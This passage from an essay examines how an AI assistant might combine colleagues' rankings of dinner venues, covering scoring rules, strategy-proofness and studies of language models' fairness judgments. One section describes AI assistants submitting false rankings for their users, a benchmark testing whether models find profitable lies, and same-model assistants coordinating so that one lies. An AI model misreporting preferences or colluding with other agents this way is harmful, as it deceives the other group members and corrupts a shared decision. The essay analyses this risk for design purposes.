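Studies of how models divide money, goods or work have mostly found that they favor a high total benefit. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models allocate resources in a simulated society and found a strong utilitarian tendency that often led to severe inequality. Persuasive messages and limits on the models' reasoning easily changed their allocations. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same tendency, including *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, by Benjamin Cookson, Soroush Ebadian and Nisarg Shah.

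In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna compared how models and people divide resources. They found that the models' divisions generally didn't match what people prefer, and that some models behaved very differently when they could pick a division from a menu.

An older paper, *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) by Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine, compared adding people's utilities with multiplying them. Multiplying gives a low score to any option that leaves somebody with almost nothing. In the example of the five colleagues' poor compromise, C has the highest sum, but B has the highest product and is also the choice under least misery. People strongly favored the compromises with the highest product. Language models' judgments differed from people's in important respects, but developers have since replaced those models several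 times.

None of this work shows that models in general give less weight to the worst off. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the least-misery rule more often than with the additive rule in three of Du's four conditions. Du's study had no human participants, so we can't say whether Claude's choices were closer to people's than GPT's were. The findings on money and goods may also reflect the tasks used, in which a model can raise the total by giving resources to whoever uses them best. That isn't possible when a group must share one venue.

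The Maastricht team's most recent study, *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), does include human judgments, and it suggests that developers can train a model to predict them. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile started from 1,152 assessments in which people outside a group had rated how fair, satisfying and agreeable a restaurant recommendation would be for its members. Without further training, Llama was far too positive. On a scale from −3 to 3, it rated fairness at 1.82 on average, compared with 0.55 for people, and it gave nearly the same rating every time. The researchers then trained Llama and another small model, OLMo, on the assessments, and both gave more varied answers, with averages closer to the human ones.

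They used the trained OLMo to pick a rule for each group. It compared the recommendations of six rules and selected the one it expected people to rate highest. For 16 groups of five, it chose the additive rule six times, a rule under which members take turns choosing four times, least misery and most pleasure twice each, and two majority-based rules once each. A further 284 people then assessed the results:

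| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model for each group | **0.82** | 0.68 | **0.81** |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | **0.70** | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The overall differences in fairness between the rules could be due to chance. Switching rules most clearly helped groups that had split into two camps, where people rated the model's choices as significantly fairer than those of the additive rule. The five colleagues are split in the same way, although the study used ratings and didn't systematically vary the sizes of the camps.

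People rated the additive and least-misery rules about equally and the most-pleasure rule lowest, so a model that acts like Gemma 3 is probably further from human judgment than one that follows either of the first two rules. The same training method could in principle work with rankings. A developer would need people's choices on many profiles, and the Zurich, American and Swedish experiments have shown how to collect them.

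### How to test a model directly

The simplest way to find a model's middle score is to give it the 17 three-option profiles that Ambuehl and Bernheim gave the students. Each question would show five people's rankings, state that they are honest and that one option must be chosen for everybody, and ask the model to choose. It would then ask whether any other option is equally good. The options would have meaningless names so that the model couldn't favor a venue or policy for its own sake.

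The researchers should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may copy them. The researchers should also instruct the model to choose, because Du's results suggest that some models would otherwise ask the users what to do, which is often sensible but gives no information about s.

#### Separating the ranks from the layout

A model may favor an option because of its label or its place on the page. In an example from *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car and always picked whichever was labeled A. The paper treats such behavior as a sign of indifference and shows that averaging a model's answers over both orders makes its other choices easier to predict.

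With three options there are six ways to assign the labels, so the test should use all six equally often. It should also shuffle the order of the five people and use all three layouts the students saw, since the layout affected how strongly students avoided last places. In Ann, Ben and Cara's cycle, each option gets one first, one second and one last place, so if a model picks the first-listed option more than a third of the time, the listing order is affecting its choices.

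Shuffling also helps when results are close. If a model picks the compromise half the time on one profile, it may be indifferent, or it may always choose the option in the middle column. We can distinguish these explanations only by comparing its choices across the shuffled versions.

#### Estimating s

On the ten profiles where the compromise beats the majority's favorite only above some cutoff for s, different rules would leave different patterns:

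| Rule | Cutoff 1/3 (one profile) | Cutoff 1/2 (three profiles) | Cutoff 3/5 (one profile) | Cutoffs 2/3 to 4/5 (five profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or Condorcet | Favorite | Favorite | Favorite | Favorite |
| Borda | Compromise | Tie | Favorite | Favorite |
| s between 3/5 and 2/3 | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise | Favorite |
| s above 4/5 | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |

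Plurality and Condorcet's rule give the same results here, so the test would need some of the four-option profiles from the Zurich experiment to tell them apart.

Since models don't always repeat their choices, the estimate should allow for chance. A common approach assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(kS), where S is the option's total score for a given s, and k measures how reliably the model's choices follow the scores. With s = 0.65 and k = 4, the five colleagues' totals are 2 for A, 3.25 for B and 3 for C, so the model would choose B about 73 percent of the time, C about 27 percent and A less than 1 percent. The researcher would then find the values of s and k that make the model's actual choices most probable.

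A hundred answers per profile would estimate a share near 50 percent to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 would estimate it to within 5. But repeating one prompt only measures how much the model's answers to that prompt vary. Because a restaurant story changed some of the choices in Du's test, researchers should estimate s separately for several wordings and report the spread. If s is 0.4 when the options are jobs and 0.8 when they are charities, the average of 0.6 would match the median student even though neither estimate does.

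Matching the overall human percentages wouldn't be enough either. The students chose B for the five colleagues 61 percent of the time. Most of them followed one rule fairly closely, but different students followed different rules. A model that chose B at random in 61 percent of conversations would match that share without following any student's rule.

A model might also switch between several rules. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several orderings describe a model's preferences better than one. The paper concerns models' own preferences, but the same could be true of how they choose for others. Researchers could test this by checking whether a single s or a mixture of two or three rules better predicts choices on held-out profiles.

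#### Does the model recognize the problem?

Unlike most of the students, a language model has encountered the Borda rule and the Condorcet paradox in its training data, and a neat table of rankings resembles a textbook exercise. The model may then calculate Borda totals because they seem to be the expected answer. Hosseini and colleagues found that models use the standard algorithm when nobody specifies a goal, which makes this a serious possibility. Newer models may also have been trained on the published Zurich results.

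Maura-Rivero and colleagues also discuss the link between reward learning and the Borda rule, but this is a weaker reason to expect a Borda pattern. The link concerns how developers merge raters' judgments, and doesn't imply that the trained model will use the rule to choose a venue for other people.

Researchers can make recognition less likely by putting the rankings into ordinary messages, such as "I'd love C, B would do, please not A", though phrases like "would do" reveal how strongly people feel and need to be the same for everyone. They can also use profiles that don't appear in the Zurich study. For example, if four of seven people rank the options C, B, A and three rank them A, B, C, the compromise, B, wins when s exceeds 4/7. A model that gives the Borda answer to the table but a more concave answer to the messages is probably treating the table as an exercise, and the messages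 are the more relevant case for an office assistant.

#### Hiding one option's ranks

Researchers could also repeat the Zurich test in which an option is withdrawn. They would give the model the profile in which one person ranks the options ABC, another ranks them ACB, and three rank them BAC. The model would choose once with all three options available, once with C unavailable but still in everyone's ranking, and once with C erased from the rankings.

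If the model chose A in the first form and B in the other two, it would be counting places only among the available options. If it chose A both in the first form and when C was unavailable but visible, it would be behaving like most of the students. If it often chose A even after C was erased, it would be making mistakes or responding to something other than the rankings.

As with the students, this wouldn't show whether the model gives weight to ranks as such or treats them as clues to how strongly people feel. Researchers can test the second explanation more cleanly with a model, because they can ask it in separate conversations how much people usually gain from getting their second choice instead of their last, without affecting its other choices. They can also add a sentence to the original prompt saying that people in a survey liked their second choice almost as much as their first,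 or that they liked it barely more than their last. This should change the model's s sharply if it uses ranks only to estimate intensity, and not at all if it gives weight only to the ranks themselves.

#### Which model, and when?

The result for one model would be weak evidence about another. Du's three models had the same information and the same ability to apply both rules, yet often recommended different options. The small models of 2025 made mistakes on rules that the larger models of 2026 applied perfectly, so even a failure that looks like a preference may disappear in the next version. With 17 profiles, three layouts and 100 answers to each combination, the basic test requires 5,100 short questions. That is few enough that a developer could run it on every new version of an assistant, in the wording the assistant will receive in use.

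## Can users gain by misreporting their rankings, and which rules resist it?

An assistant that uses a middle score of s = 0.7 books B for the five colleagues if they all rank the venues honestly. But one of the three who like C best can change the result by reporting C, A, B instead of C, B, A. This takes 0.7 points from B and gives them to A, the venue that colleague likes least. C then has the highest total and wins, so the two colleagues who rank C last lose the compromise the rule was supposed to give them.

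The trick works only if exactly one person tries it:

| Supporters of C who report C, A, B | A | B | C | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | **3.5** | 3 | B |
| One | 2.7 | 2.8 | **3** | C |
| Two | **3.4** | 2.1 | 3 | A |
| Three | **4.1** | 1.4 | 3 | A |

If two supporters of C misreport this way, all three end up with their last choice. If one of the two users who favor A expects a single false report, that user can counter it by ranking the venues B, A, C, which gives B 3.1 points and makes it win again.

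When s is above 3/4, the supporters of C can't make C win on this profile. If one of them misreports, B still wins, and if two do, A wins. Under antiplurality, B wins if everyone is honest. If all three supporters of C report C, A, B, then A has 5 points, C 3 and B 2, so C's supporters get the venue they like least.

A very high s can still reward misreporting on some profiles. Suppose four colleagues rank the venues C, B, A and a fifth ranks them A, B, C. With s = 0.9, B beats C by 4.5 points to 4, so the fifth colleague avoids their last choice. But if any one of the four moves A above B, B drops to 3.6 points and C wins. C still wins if two or three of them do this.

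### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more possible winners, the only deterministic strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one person's favorite always wins. Every other deterministic rule with that many possible winners gives somebody a reason to misreport for at least one combination of rankings.

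The first step of a proof shows what goes wrong with s = 0.7. Suppose one person changes their report and the winner changes from X to Y. Under a strategy-proof rule, the first report must rank X above Y, because otherwise someone who honestly held that ranking would gain by sending the second report. By the same reasoning, the second report must rank Y above X. The person must therefore reverse the order of X and Y to change the winner from one to the other. The example breaks this requirement, because the colleague changed the winner from B to C while ranking C above B both times. An argument much like the one for Arrow's theorem uses this requirement to show that the rule must have a dictator. The requirement resembles Arrow's independence condition, which is why some theorists defend that condition as a protection against false reports.

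The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. If the number of people is odd, majority rule is then the only strategy-proof rule that treats all people alike and both options alike (Athanasoglou, 2025). An assistant that offers just two venues can therefore prevent manipulation by using majority rule, but it can't use the same rankings to pick the two, or users will have a reason to misreport to influence which venues are offered.

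The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use lotteries, or groups whose possible rankings are limited in advance. It shows only that a user can gain by lying in at least one case, not that such lies are common or easy to find.

### How much can one false ranking change?

With three options, a user can misreport in two useful ways. They can move their second choice to last place, which takes s points away from it and helps their favorite. Or they can move their second choice to first place, which gives it 1 − s more points and helps it beat their last choice. With s = 0.7, the first trick shifts 0.7 points and the second only 0.3. Concave rules are therefore most vulnerable to users who rank the compromise last, and these are often the same users whose favorite would lose to the compromise under the rule.

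Under the Borda rule, both tricks shift half a point. Unequal totals also differ by at least half a point, so one person can at best turn a narrow defeat into a tie. Macmillan's *Manipulability and the Borda Count* states the theorem that, with exactly three candidates, no single voter can replace one outright winner with another they prefer.

Two people misreporting together can affect the result more than one can alone. The Borda rule picks C for the five colleagues, by 3 points to B's 2.5. If one of the two who favor A reports B, A, C, then B and C tie at 3. If both do, B wins by 3.5 to 3. Here the false reports make B, the compromise, win, whereas with s = 0.7 they make it lose. *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules* also finds that scoring rules between plurality and Borda behave very differently under manipulation from those between Borda and antiplurality.

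### Majority votes along a line

With the five colleagues' rankings, nobody can gain by misreporting under pairwise majority voting. C is the Condorcet winner, and the three who prefer it already have what they want. The other two rank C below both A and B, so misreporting can't reduce its support in either contest.

The same holds whenever an odd number of people rank options that lie on a line, as these do with B in the middle. The median person's favorite then wins, so someone whose favorite lies to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favorite to the right of it, which moves the result further from what they want.

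This protection depends on the assistant accepting only rankings that fit the line. Suppose two people rank the venues A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. B beats both other venues. If one of the first two people instead reports A, C, B, then C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, each by three votes to two. If the assistant settles this cycle by drawing lots, each venue has a one in three chance. The person who lied prefers this to getting B for certain if they value B less than halfway between their last choice and their first.

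The assistant can prevent this by rejecting the ranking A, C, B, or by asking people only for their favorite and booking the median one. Both require everyone to agree on the order of the venues along a line. Distance from the office might provide that order, but people usually also care about price, food and noise, and may not order the venues the same way.

### Resistant rules and unpopular outcomes

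Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how hard voting rules are to exploit. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in groups of 5 to 21 voters choosing among three to six options. Each network was given its own utilities and some information about the other voters' preferences, such as which option would win each head-to-head vote. The other voters always reported their true rankings.

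The networks readily learned to exploit the Borda rule. Ranked-choice voting resisted them well, although a voter who knew every ballot could have gained quite a lot by misreporting. Overall, the two most resistant of the eight rules were Condorcet extensions: the Simpson–Kramer rule and Split Cycle, a newer method that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. When the researchers placed voters and options in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks failed to gain by misreporting under either rule.

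People tend not to follow these rules when they choose for others. Few of the Zurich planners used a Condorcet rule or a runoff, and many used the Borda rule. In the 2024 abstract, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that principles that make manipulation difficult lead to outcomes people find unappealing, and that this is partly why good procedures are hard to design. For the five colleagues, the resistant rules pick C, while most of the students chose B.

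Holliday and colleagues did not test any concave scoring rule, so their evidence doesn't show how often such a rule would fail in practice. The conflict also arises in only a minority of cases, because the median student's rule and majority rule usually pick the same option.

In their 2021 version, Ambuehl and Bernheim treat manipulation as a limit on what a planner can achieve, not on what the planner should want. The students who chose B were judging an outcome, knowing that the rankings were honest, so they were not endorsing s = 0.7 as a procedure for people who can game it. If one colleague lies, an agent using that procedure books C, as it would under majority rule. If two lie, it books A, which only about 1 percent of the students chose.

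### Drawing lots

An assistant can use random dictatorship, which means picking a colleague at random and booking that person's favorite. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when they are picked, and then they get whatever they ranked first.

Gibbard showed in 1977 how little else is possible. As Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, explains, every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of two kinds of procedure: those in which a single person decides and those in which only two options can win. Three such lotteries would give the five colleagues these chances:

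| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random colleague's favorite | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| A coin flip between a random colleague's top two | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| A majority vote between two random venues | 0% | 33% | 67% |

No strategy-proof lottery that treats all colleagues and all venues alike can book B more than half the time. When one person's ranking decides, their second choice can't have a better chance than their first, or they would gain by swapping the two in their reported ranking. When only two venues can win, B's chance averages one in three. A planner who wants a guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting must therefore accept another venue at least half the time, even if B seems clearly right.

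Under the lottery that favors B most, the agent still books A one time in five, although three of the five colleagues rank A last. Over a series of monthly dinners, the draws would even out somewhat, but people may find it hard to accept a random draw for a single important decision, particularly if they can't check it.

### Hiding the other rankings

To bury B successfully, a supporter of C needs to know that B, not A, is the main threat to C. Suppose this person knows nothing about the other users' rankings and regards every ranking as equally likely. Swapping A and B in the report then leaves C's chance of winning unchanged, because this person has no information that distinguishes the two venues. The swap only makes A, which this person likes less, more likely to win than B, so an honest report is better.

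Kim proved more generally that when no option has an advantage beforehand and people know only how preferences are distributed, essentially every efficient rule that uses rankings gives them a reason to rank honestly. An assistant can therefore keep its concave rule if its users know that little about one another's preferences.

Colleagues usually know something about each other's preferences. Someone who ranks the venues C, B, A and expects most others to do the same will see B as C's main rival, so they may be tempted to bury B by ranking it last. The assistant can still avoid revealing more. If it collects rankings in a group chat, the last person to answer sees everyone else's, so it should collect them privately and announce nothing until everyone has replied.

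In the experiments with neural networks, networks that knew only who would win if everyone were honest gained 30 to 40 percent as much by misreporting against ranked-choice voting as a voter with full information would. This information helped them little or not at all against the Simpson–Kramer rule and Split Cycle. But in two of the three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks could gain at least a little against all eight rules when they knew the winner of every head-to-head contest.

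The assistant could also keep its rule secret, but this is a weaker defense. Users can often work out the rule from past bookings, and secrecy prevents them from checking whether the assistant applied it correctly.

### When is it enough to ask for rankings?

Perhaps people would have less reason to lie if the agent asked for more than a ranking. Carroll gives an example with one user and four options, W, X, Y and Z. The planner's aims depend only on the user's ranking:

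| User's ranking | What the planner wants |
|---|---|
| W, Z, X, Y | A coin flip between W and Z |
| X, Y, W, Z | A coin flip between X and Y |
| W, X, Y, Z | Either coin flip |

The planner can let the user choose between the two coin flips. If it may ask only for a ranking, it has to assign one of the coin flips to the third row. Some users with that ranking will prefer the other coin flip, and they can get it by reporting a different ranking. So even a planner who cares only about rankings can sometimes do better by letting people act on how strongly they feel.

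Carroll shows that this advantage disappears under a stricter requirement. Suppose people know their own rankings but are unsure how strong their preferences are, and what others know could change their view of that strength. Ann may be sure she prefers a quiet venue to a loud one, while Ben knows something about the loud one that would change how much she minds it. The designer wants honesty to remain best for everyone even after all such information comes out, however it affects the strength of people's preferences. If any procedure can achieve the designer's aims under this requirement, a procedure that asks only for rankings can too. The result holds even if other people's information affects the strength of preferences only very slightly.

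The result assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, unless the designer also allows for people who don't judge gambles by their expected utility. More importantly for an agent, it assumes that the planner's aims depend on rankings alone. Carroll considers it clear that a planner who wants the highest total utility should ask about intensity. The argument therefore supports an assistant that avoids last choices for their own sake, but not one that uses s to estimate how much people like each venue. It also doesn't guarantee that any procedure will work, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to s = 0.7.

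### When AI assistants submit the rankings

Many people would not bother to work out how misreporting their ranking of dinner venues could get them one they prefer, but their AI assistants might. Ten venues can be ranked in only about 3.6 million ways, so a program given the rule and the other users' reports can try them all.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models find such lies. The benchmark contains 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, ranked-choice voting and a version of the Copeland rule. The model receives its true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the method for breaking ties. In exactly half of the elections, the model can get a winner it prefers by lying, and a program finds the lie by checking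 every possible ballot. The prompts ask the model to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

The benchmark's published success rates are for simple strategies, not language models. In elections where a profitable lie exists, an honest ballot never counts as a success, a random ballot succeeds 22 percent of the time, and the program that checks every possible ballot always succeeds. The random ballot's success rate ranges from 13 percent under the Borda rule to 30 percent under ranked-choice voting. A model that scored near 22 percent would show little strategic skill. The benchmark also counts false ballots in elections where no lie can help, which separates skilled manipulation from indiscriminate lying. A developer could add a concave scoring rule to the benchmark, since the checking program works for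 any rule with a finite number of possible ballots.

Experiments on matching, in which a procedure assigns each person a different place, such as a job or a school, give some idea of how models behave. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings under five procedures, with everyone's preferences known. Under deferred acceptance, where honesty is always best for the applicants, the models were honest about 95 percent of the time on two sets of preferences, compared with about 55 percent for people in a similar experiment. When participants took turns choosing in a random order, which is also strategy-proof, the models were honest 99 to 100 percent of the time.

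The models behaved differently under the Boston mechanism, which makes the places assigned in each round final. Someone who misses out on a popular first choice may find that their second choice is already full, so listing a safer option first can get them a better place. The models often misreported under this procedure, and many of those that did got a better place. These results suggest that capable assistants will often be honest when honesty gets the best result and exploit a rule when it doesn't. But the models also misreported under some complicated procedures where lying was useless or harmful, so a rule needs to be easy to understand as well as strategy-proof.

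A short explanation can reduce misreporting. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models on deferred acceptance and found that the models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2 percent when the prompt explained that a rejection only redirects an applicant to the next school on their list. Prompts that asked the models to plan ahead or think about other participants made their choices worse overall. An assistant that uses a strategy-proof rule should therefore explain why honesty is safe, which it can't do if it keeps the rule secret. An assistant with s = 0.7 can't truthfully tell its users that honesty is safe.

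Honest AI representatives would not remove the problem, because users can lie to them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies this in theory, treating what each person tells their AI representative as a strategic choice. If a supporter of C falsely tells their assistant that they prefer A to B, an honest assistant will submit that ranking.

Using the same model for everyone creates another danger. Suppose each of C's three supporters has an assistant built on the same model, and the rule is s = 0.7. If each assistant calculates that burying B would help its user, assuming the others will be honest, all three bury B and the group gets A.

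More careful assistants might misreport only some of the time. Suppose C is worth 100 to each of the three users and A is worth 0, and the two users who favor A remain honest. If B is a good compromise worth 80, the three users' assistants reach a balance when each lies about 9 percent of the time, at which point lying and honesty are equally good for each of them. A then wins about 2 percent of the time. If B is a poor compromise worth 20, each lies about 29 percent of the time and A wins about 20 percent of the time. If the assistants can communicate, they can do better by agreeing that exactly one will lie, which makes C win every time.

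## Should an agent adopt the rule most people use, and who may decide?

Suppose the assistant can count on honest rankings, because it collected them privately and its users know little about one another's tastes. It still needs a rule, and it could use the one that most people would use in its place. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- The people an agent serves broadly agree on how to combine rankings fairly.
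- Their choices in experiments reveal what they agree on.
- An agent that chooses for people should follow the view of fairness they share, not its developer's.

If all three are true, the assistant should use a middle score between 3/5 and 2/3, like the median Zurich student, and book B for the five colleagues. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention a version of this argument for governments in a footnote. They say policy makers in representative democracies arguably "ought to defer to citizens' judgments" about how to combine preferences, in which case experiments like theirs would bear on what governments should do. They don't defend this view, and they aim to describe how people choose, not how anyone ought to choose.

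### Do people share a view of fairness?

People only partly agree on a rule. Most of the Zurich students fitted a concave rule, but the two most common individual rules were the Borda rule and near-antiplurality, which give different results for the five colleagues.

Choosing one rule for people who favor different ones is itself an aggregation problem. Suppose the assistant asks the colleagues which middle score they consider fair, and three say 0.5 while two say 0.9. The median answer is 0.5, which leads to C, but the average is 0.66, which leads to B. The assistant would first have to decide how to combine their views of fairness.

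Almost no students used plurality, which counts only first places, and the Americans, Swedes and Germans in the later experiments also leaned toward compromise. An agent could reject plurality because so few people use it, but it would still not know whether to book B or C.

### Do experimental choices reveal it?

People's choices are a poor guide to their principles if they decide differently from one case to the next. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examined how people would allocate kidneys. Participants varied so much in how they decided that the study casts doubt on whether models fitted to their choices could represent them, and combining inaccurate models of individuals can't produce an accurate picture of the group. The Zurich planners were more consistent, perhaps because they had only ranks to consider.

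The larger problem is that the planners were partly guessing how strongly people felt. Suppose a student assumed that people like their last choice much less than their second, but the assistant has years of venue ratings showing that they like it nearly as much. Copying the student's decision would then repeat the mistake. The assistant should keep the student's concern for people who get a bad outcome, but use the ratings instead of the guess.

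That concern would probably remain even with better information. Ambuehl and colleagues had members of the German public, like the legislators, guess citizens' willingness to pay. The public's average guesses of €17.18, €7.98 and −€0.55 for a first, second and last choice imply a middle score of about 0.48. Respondents picked the compromise 53 percent of the time, but would have picked it 39 percent of the time if they had maximized the total of their own guesses. A developer could test this more directly by showing planners real ratings next to the rankings and recording how many still choose B.

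### Should an agent defer to what people do?

The German study also shows why common practice can't justify a rule on its own. In another part, legislators and members of the public decided which payment plans a stranger could choose from. One menu offered nothing now and €24 in six months, €3 now and €15 later, or €6 now and €3 later. More than half of the legislators removed the plan that paid the most now from such menus, and the public intervened slightly more often.

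An agent that copied this behavior would hide options from its users for their own good. Anyone who thinks an assistant should respect its users' preferences will probably object to that. If they do, they can't consistently believe that it should do whatever most people do when they choose for others.

A defender of the argument can reply that the two cases differ because removing a payment plan overrides one person's judgment about their own money, while no booking can satisfy five colleagues who want different venues. The agent therefore needs some standard for choosing a venue, and one that most people accept is easier to justify than one a developer happens to like. I find this reply persuasive, but it supports asking the five colleagues more than copying 405 students in Zurich. Unlike a government, which can't consult every citizen on every decision, an office assistant can usually consult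 everyone it serves.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

The principle people choose after reflection may deserve more deference than their habits. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people judge principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, so that they can't favor it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants.

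Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. Some fields had many trees and others had few. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and each participant chose the principle it would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping the players on the richest fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose before they learned which field they would get, and others chose afterward.

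The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off:

| Study | Participants | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect | |

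If half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, then odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 percent of people behind the veil of ignorance did so.

The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the larger repeat, some participants had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching. Among them, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen the highest total and would now gain by switching, the respective figures were 29 percent and 33 percent.

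Attitudes to risk explained little of this. In the basic version, they accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 percent. But participants wrote those explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons.

The result also depends on wording, since the effect disappeared when participants saw bar charts without descriptions of the principles. It conflicts with the experiments that Ambuehl and Bernheim cite, in which people behind a veil tended to choose the highest total. Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles. They suggest testing hybrids, which people favored in some earlier experiments, that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the total. They accept that such evidence can help people decide which principle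 is right but can't settle the question.

These findings give the assistant more reason to look out for people in need than to use a high middle score. The participants knew who had the poorest field, but a ranking doesn't show whether the person who gets their last choice is badly off.

### What other defaults have in their favor

Majority rule is the easiest default to explain to the people who lose. If the assistant books C, it can tell the two who wanted A that three colleagues preferred C to either alternative. If it books B, the three can ask why sparing one person their last choice should count more than one and a half times as much as giving one person their first, and the assistant would have to cite a number that somebody chose. Majority rule also doesn't require the assistant to guess how strongly people feel, and it gives every colleague the same say in each comparison. But scoring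 rules treat people equally too, and a majority's legitimacy weakens if the same two people lose every month.

The Borda rule suits an agent that has no idea which gap between adjacent choices is larger, and a designer who wants a different middle score has to give a reason for it. But equal gaps are still an assumption, and not knowing how strongly users feel doesn't address the objection that giving someone their last choice is bad in itself. The rule also depends on users ranking honestly, and Borda is said to have described it as intended for honest men.

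A veto or minimum standard deals with grave harms better than any middle score. The assistant could let each user exclude a venue on stated grounds, such as an allergy, a lack of wheelchair access or a price they can't afford, and then apply an ordinary rule to the rest. The grounds are essential because if everyone could veto their last choice without giving a reason, the two users would exclude C and the three users would exclude A, leaving B, as under antiplurality. An agent also has to decide in advance whether an excluded venue still counts in the rankings, since that can change the winner.

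This protection matters more as groups grow. Suppose a department of 40 people splits between two favorites, and everyone ranks the compromise second. With s = 0.65, the compromise wins only if the smaller side has at least 15 members, so one person who can't get into the building would have no protection. Raising s to 0.98 would protect that person, but it would also let one colleague who mildly dislikes the food overrule the other 39. If a veto requires a stated reason, the agent can distinguish between these two cases.

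### Taking turns

If the five colleagues dine together every month, the assistant doesn't have to find one venue that is fair by itself. It could let each of them choose in turn, which gives A two dinners out of five and C three. Using the invented utilities from the first section, each person's total over five dinners would be:

| Plan | Good compromise: each of the two | Good compromise: each of the three | Poor compromise: each of the two | Poor compromise: each of the three |
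|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Always C | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Taking turns | 200 | 300 | 200 | 300 |

Everyone does better with B every month if B is a good compromise, and with turns if it is a poor one. The two who like A prefer turns if B is worth less than 40 to them, and the three who like C prefer turns if it is worth less than 60 to them. An assistant that always books B to spare people their last choice could therefore leave all five worse off than a rota would.

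Taking turns needs no middle score, and it gives people no reason to lie, because each person names a venue only for their own night. It works less well if people join and leave the group, or if some dinners matter far more than others. A later turn also can't make up for a serious harm, such as an allergic reaction.

A designer should judge any rule differently if it will be used repeatedly. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies rules that a group adopts once and then uses many times, and judges them by how they treat voters across all the decisions. By that standard, booking C every month looks much worse than booking it once.

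Higher stakes are mainly a reason to find out more before choosing, including whether anyone seriously objects. They also make what people chose in the experiments a weaker guide, since those experiments involved only small stakes.

### Who should pick the rule?

An agent that chose as people do might still lack their permission to choose. Researchers do not appear to have asked people whether an AI chooser should follow the rule those people would use themselves, but the German experiment included a related question about human planners. Members of the public could give the choice of foundation to a legislator, an ordinary citizen, or a citizen who resembled a typical legislator in age, education and other traits. Nearly 70 percent preferred the ordinary citizen, and just over 10 percent preferred the legislator.

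People didn't seem to expect the three groups to decide differently, since 60 percent predicted exactly the same choices from all of them. Ambuehl and colleagues suspect that people's preference for who decides comes from a general distrust of politicians, or a wish to give power to people who usually have little. Because people cared who made the decision even when they expected the same result, matching the human middle score may do little to make an AI chooser acceptable.

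Du separates the ability to apply a rule from the authority to choose one. Several parties could claim that authority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organization, the operator and the user among those an agent may serve, and treats deciding whose interests come first as a matter of governance as well as engineering.

#### Rules that designers chose

In practice, designers have often chosen the rule. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built WeBuildAI with a food charity in Pittsburgh to help decide which organization should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build models of their preferences, and the system combined the models' rankings with the Borda rule.

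The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a Condorcet extension, to combine predicted rankings. If majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majority wins that lead from one option to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win. One option beats another if its strongest chain to that option is stronger than the strongest chain back.

Both systems' rules would pick C for the five colleagues, although most Zurich students picked B. The two rules give different results on the five-person cycle from an earlier section, where the Borda rule picks B and the Schulze method leaves A and B tied.

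*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the simulated election, in which the Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings and combines them with the Schulze method, did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. This shows that the whole step is valuable, but not that the Schulze method is better than other rules. The predictions also have to be equally accurate for everyone. If the system predicts one person's ranking badly, even a fair rule will give weight to opinions that person doesn't hold.

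#### Can theory choose?

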